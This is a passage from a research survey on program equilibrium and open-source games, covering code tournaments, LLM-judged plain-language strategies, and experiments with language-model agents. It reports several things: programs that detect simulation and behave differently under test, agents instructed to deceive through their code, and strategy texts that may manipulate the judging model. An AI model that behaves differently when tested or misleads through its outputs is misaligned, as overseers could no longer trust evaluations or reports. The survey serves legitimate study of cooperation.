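All three scored less than DefectBot. Filan, who took part in the contest, says that looking for a string that means "I will cooperate" doesn't quite make sense on reflection, but thinks simple text checks were better than nothing for authors who couldn't write anything smarter.

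Recognising particular programs worked much better. Each person could submit up to three programs, at most one in secret, so entrants could study many of the opposing programs in advance. The second-place program contained prepared responses to known opponents, and Filan's third-place program seems to have done something similar. In these cases the author did most of the reading before the match, and the program only had to look up its response.

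Some entrants submitted programs to help other programs. One submitted three that favoured the likely winner, then bet on that winner. Filan realised afterward that the best plan would have been to submit three programs, two of which cooperated only with the third. Multicore's winning program had four such supporters, none of which Multicore had arranged. By Multicore's count, the top five would have finished in the same order without the extra points from supporters. Under the rules of the Manifold sequel, players are asked not to form secret alliances.

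Programs could also detect when an opponent was simulating them, because the organiser's simulation function ran them slightly differently from the real match. One entry used this to shut down the whole tournament whenever another program simulated it, and under the rules the simulating program lost its place. Multicore avoided this with its own simulator, which copied the real conditions. Kovařík and colleagues assume in their testing game that a program cannot distinguish a test from real use. In this contest, that held only when the simulating program's author had reproduced the real conditions.

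### Strategies in plain language

*The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a contest announced in 2025, uses strategies written as a few paragraphs of ordinary text instead of code. One strategy acts as the dictator and divides a fixed sum between itself and another. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both texts and decides what the dictator would do. Every strategy plays every other, sometimes as dictator and sometimes as recipient.

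A player's payoff is the logarithm of the share it receives, which favours even splits. Suppose two strategies divide 10 units twice, swapping roles in between. If each takes 9 as dictator, each gets ln 9 + ln 1, or about 2.2. If each splits evenly, each gets 2 ln 5, or about 3.2. But a dictator always gains by taking more from a recipient that wouldn't respond, so the game still rewards exploiting players that are generous unconditionally.

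The organiser chose plain language because programs that analyse each other had proved too hard to write. The complexity a program needs to analyse its opponent also makes it harder for the opponent to analyse. A reader of the announcement objected that the winning text might be whatever manipulates the model into favouring its author, regardless of the other strategy. The organiser reviews the texts by hand and rejects clear attempts at manipulation. Subtler wording could still influence the model, so a high score may reflect persuasive writing as well as a good strategy. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) studies cooperation under mutual transparency in the same setting.

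### Can a language model read a strategy?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. For each, a model read the code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot. The researchers then ran the match to check the prediction.

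Names and comments can reveal a strategy, so the comments were removed and three versions of the code were tested. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did almost equally well on all three.

| Version of the code | Correct predictions by o4-mini |
|---|---|
| Original names | 87.6% |
| Strategy names replaced | 88.0% |
| All names scrambled | 84.2% |

Scrambling names is far weaker than the cryptographic obfuscation described earlier, because it leaves the program's structure in place. Models did better when they reasoned step by step before answering. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. All the models had more trouble with strategies that randomise.

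Random errors at this rate would not prevent cooperation, since two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium with error rates of up to 40%. But a language model's errors aren't random in this way, so an author who finds a defecting program that the model mistakes for a cooperator can exploit the model every time. No program can exploit DupocBot this way if its proof system is sound.

The test also asked about only one opponent, whereas a program in a program game has to predict how the other side will respond to it when each may be reading the other's code. The strategies come from a well-known library, so the models may have learned about some of them in training.

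### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs for repeated play. Two agents, both running the model Kimi K2, played ten stages. In each stage, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs, which could read each other's code, played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

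The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. Taking a coin of the other player's colour lowers that player's score by 2, so a cooperative player collects only coins of its own colour.

The agents had one of three instructions:

- a payoff maximiser tried to score as much as possible;
- a cooperative agent tried to score well without deceiving or exploiting anyone;
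- a deceptive agent tried to score well and could mislead its opponent, including through the way it wrote its code.

Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents all generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent, and the deceptive and payoff-maximising agents moderately exploited cooperative ones. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers did best overall.

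Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs and found the most attempts at exploitation among the deceptive agents, which were also the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. GPT-4o saw each agent's description of its own strategy, which the opponent never saw. GPT-4o's labels therefore show what the agents were trying to do, but not whether the opponent could have detected those intentions.

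The results fit the theory's prediction that deception is less useful against an opponent who can read the code, but they don't show that reading was the cause. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not run the same agents with hidden code, and a deceptive agent may have done no better because Kimi K2 was not very good at deceiving.

The researchers also traced how each program used the text of its opponent's code, and found that this use peaked in the first stage and then dropped sharply. The agents kept responding to each other, but by rewriting their programs between stages. From the second stage on, GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of programs as unrelated to what the opponent had done before. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler, because variants of tit for tat worked well and were hard to exploit. In the Coin Game, they became more complicated until the last stage.

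This affects what we can conclude about program equilibrium from the experiment. CliqueBot's cooperation is stable because the program itself reads its opponent's code and responds to any change at once. If only the program's author reads the opponent's code, an opponent who switches to defection goes unpunished until the author writes the next program. Cooperation then depends on repeated play, as it does among people who cannot read each other.

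### Simulated evolution

To find out which instructions would survive in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs from these matches to simulate a population. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of agents of type *i*, *f*ᵢ their average payoff against the current population, and *f̄* the average payoff of everyone. In this standard model, each share then changes at the rate

*x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

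so types that earn more than average spread.

In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every mixed starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mix determined which emerged. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is simple to write, whereas a conditional strategy for the Coin Game must track positions and moves.

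The paper calls these stable populations approximate program equilibria. In a full program equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to any other program. Here the only alternatives were the other two instructions given to the same model, so a fourth instruction or a stronger model might have destabilized any of the three populations.

Stronger models have since replaced all those in the study, so its scores show only how language models performed in 2025. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner left open whether programs written by language models could come with machine-checkable proofs. Models have already helped with proofs about existing programs. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models to write some of their Lean proofs of how the programs in their library play against each other.

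### Replying to code without reading it in the match

Lin and colleagues had a language model rewrite its program in response to its opponent's program. They chose code because neural networks are hard to read. A network may have billions of parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can behave the same way. A program that does the same job is short, and a language model can follow its logic.

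Tests of the method used three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the hardest one, both get 11 if they each pick the first action, but −30 if one picks the first and the other the second, so a player who is unsure of its partner has reason to avoid the first action. Agents that could read their partner's code settled on it almost immediately, for a combined payoff of 22. In a foraging task on a grid, some runs came close to the best known result, but average performance varied widely and fell in the later stages.

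As in the later stages of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the model reads the opponent's code and then writes a program that doesn't read it. The results show that readable code helps agents coordinate when neither has a reason to mislead the other. They don't test commitment or deniability, because an agent in these games cannot gain at the other's expense. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) also uses language models to write readable strategies for games with several agents.

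### Agents that learn to be transparent

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) describes an older experiment in which two learning agents had direct access to each other's decisions. The agents played a game repeatedly and adjusted their behaviour after each round. Within a round, each agent either acted independently or predicted the other's action and responded to it. Each had to act independently at least one time in a thousand so that the chain of predictions would end, as it does for the ε-grounded FairBot.

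In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both agents copy the action they predict. Let *p* be the probability that an agent predicts instead of acting independently, and let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the agents' chances of cooperating when they act independently. Their overall chances of cooperating, *w*₁ and *w*₂, then satisfy

*w*₁ = (1 − *p*)*v*₁ + *pw*₂ and *w*₂ = (1 − *p*)*v*₂ + *pw*₁.

If both cooperate when they act independently, both cooperate all the time. If one cooperates and the other defects, then at *p* = 0.999 each cooperates about half the time.

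Agents that only adjusted their own behaviour to raise their payoff always ended up defecting. Hutter therefore used two existing methods, LOLA and SOS, in which an agent predicts how the other will adjust next and can change its own behaviour to steer that adjustment. For example, suppose one agent can offer another $5 or $2 out of $10, and the other may reject the $2 offer, leaving both with nothing. The first agent earns more on average by offering $5 if the other accepts the $2 offer less than five times in eight. A LOLA agent on the receiving end can learn to reject $2 offers because this teaches the other to offer $5.

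With these methods, transparent agents reliably learned to cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation failed only among the simple learners and in the game of Chicken, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the experiment as evidence that transparent learning agents don't reach cooperation. In Chicken, each agent tried to make the other swerve, and both could end up going straight. This matches the theory, in which transparency can remove the temptation to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't determine who has to give way in Chicken.

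The choice of learning method can also create a dilemma. In another of Hutter's games, two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. Each designer would therefore choose LOLA, and both would be worse off than if they had chosen SOS. The experiment shows that agents can learn conditional cooperation, but Hutter's agents were small and played only simple games, so larger systems may not learn it.

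### Readable programs with money at stake

Smart contracts offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Many have public code, and they can hold large sums, so an author who overlooks a weakness may lose money to a stranger.

Predictable behaviour can be enough to make a program exploitable. Suppose a trading program looks for large orders that are about to go through, buys the same asset first and resells it at the higher price. Someone who knows this rule can create a token that only its creator can sell, then announce a large order for it. The trading program buys the token and cannot resell it. Even if the program's owner hid the code, anyone who watched its trades could work out the rule.

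In the $20 million loss mentioned earlier, enforcement was weak because the penalty for cheating was too small. Program games cannot represent this kind of failure, since they assume that commitments hold.

Cases like these show that people search readable systems for rules they can exploit. They don't show how often this happens, because thefts attract more attention than contracts that work as intended. They also don't show whether hiding the code would have prevented the losses. A contract that pays out when a condition is met responds to events rather than to the other side's code, so even its success would be evidence for unconditional commitments, not for programs like FairBot.
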